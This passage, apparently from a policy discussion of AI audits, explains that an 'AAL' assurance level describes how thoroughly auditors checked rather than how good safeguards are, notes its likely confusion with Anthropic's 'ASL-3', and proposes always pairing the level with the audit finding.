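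Readers could also easily misunderstand an assurance level. It describes how thoroughly auditors checked, so a company could receive an AAL-3 audit that found its safeguards very poor. "AAL-3" also looks much like "ASL-3", Anthropic's term for a set of protections, and a customer who saw "AAL-3" on a product page would probably take it as praise. The level should therefore always appear with the finding, as in "AAL-2 audit, March 2026: safeguards inadequate against theft of the model".
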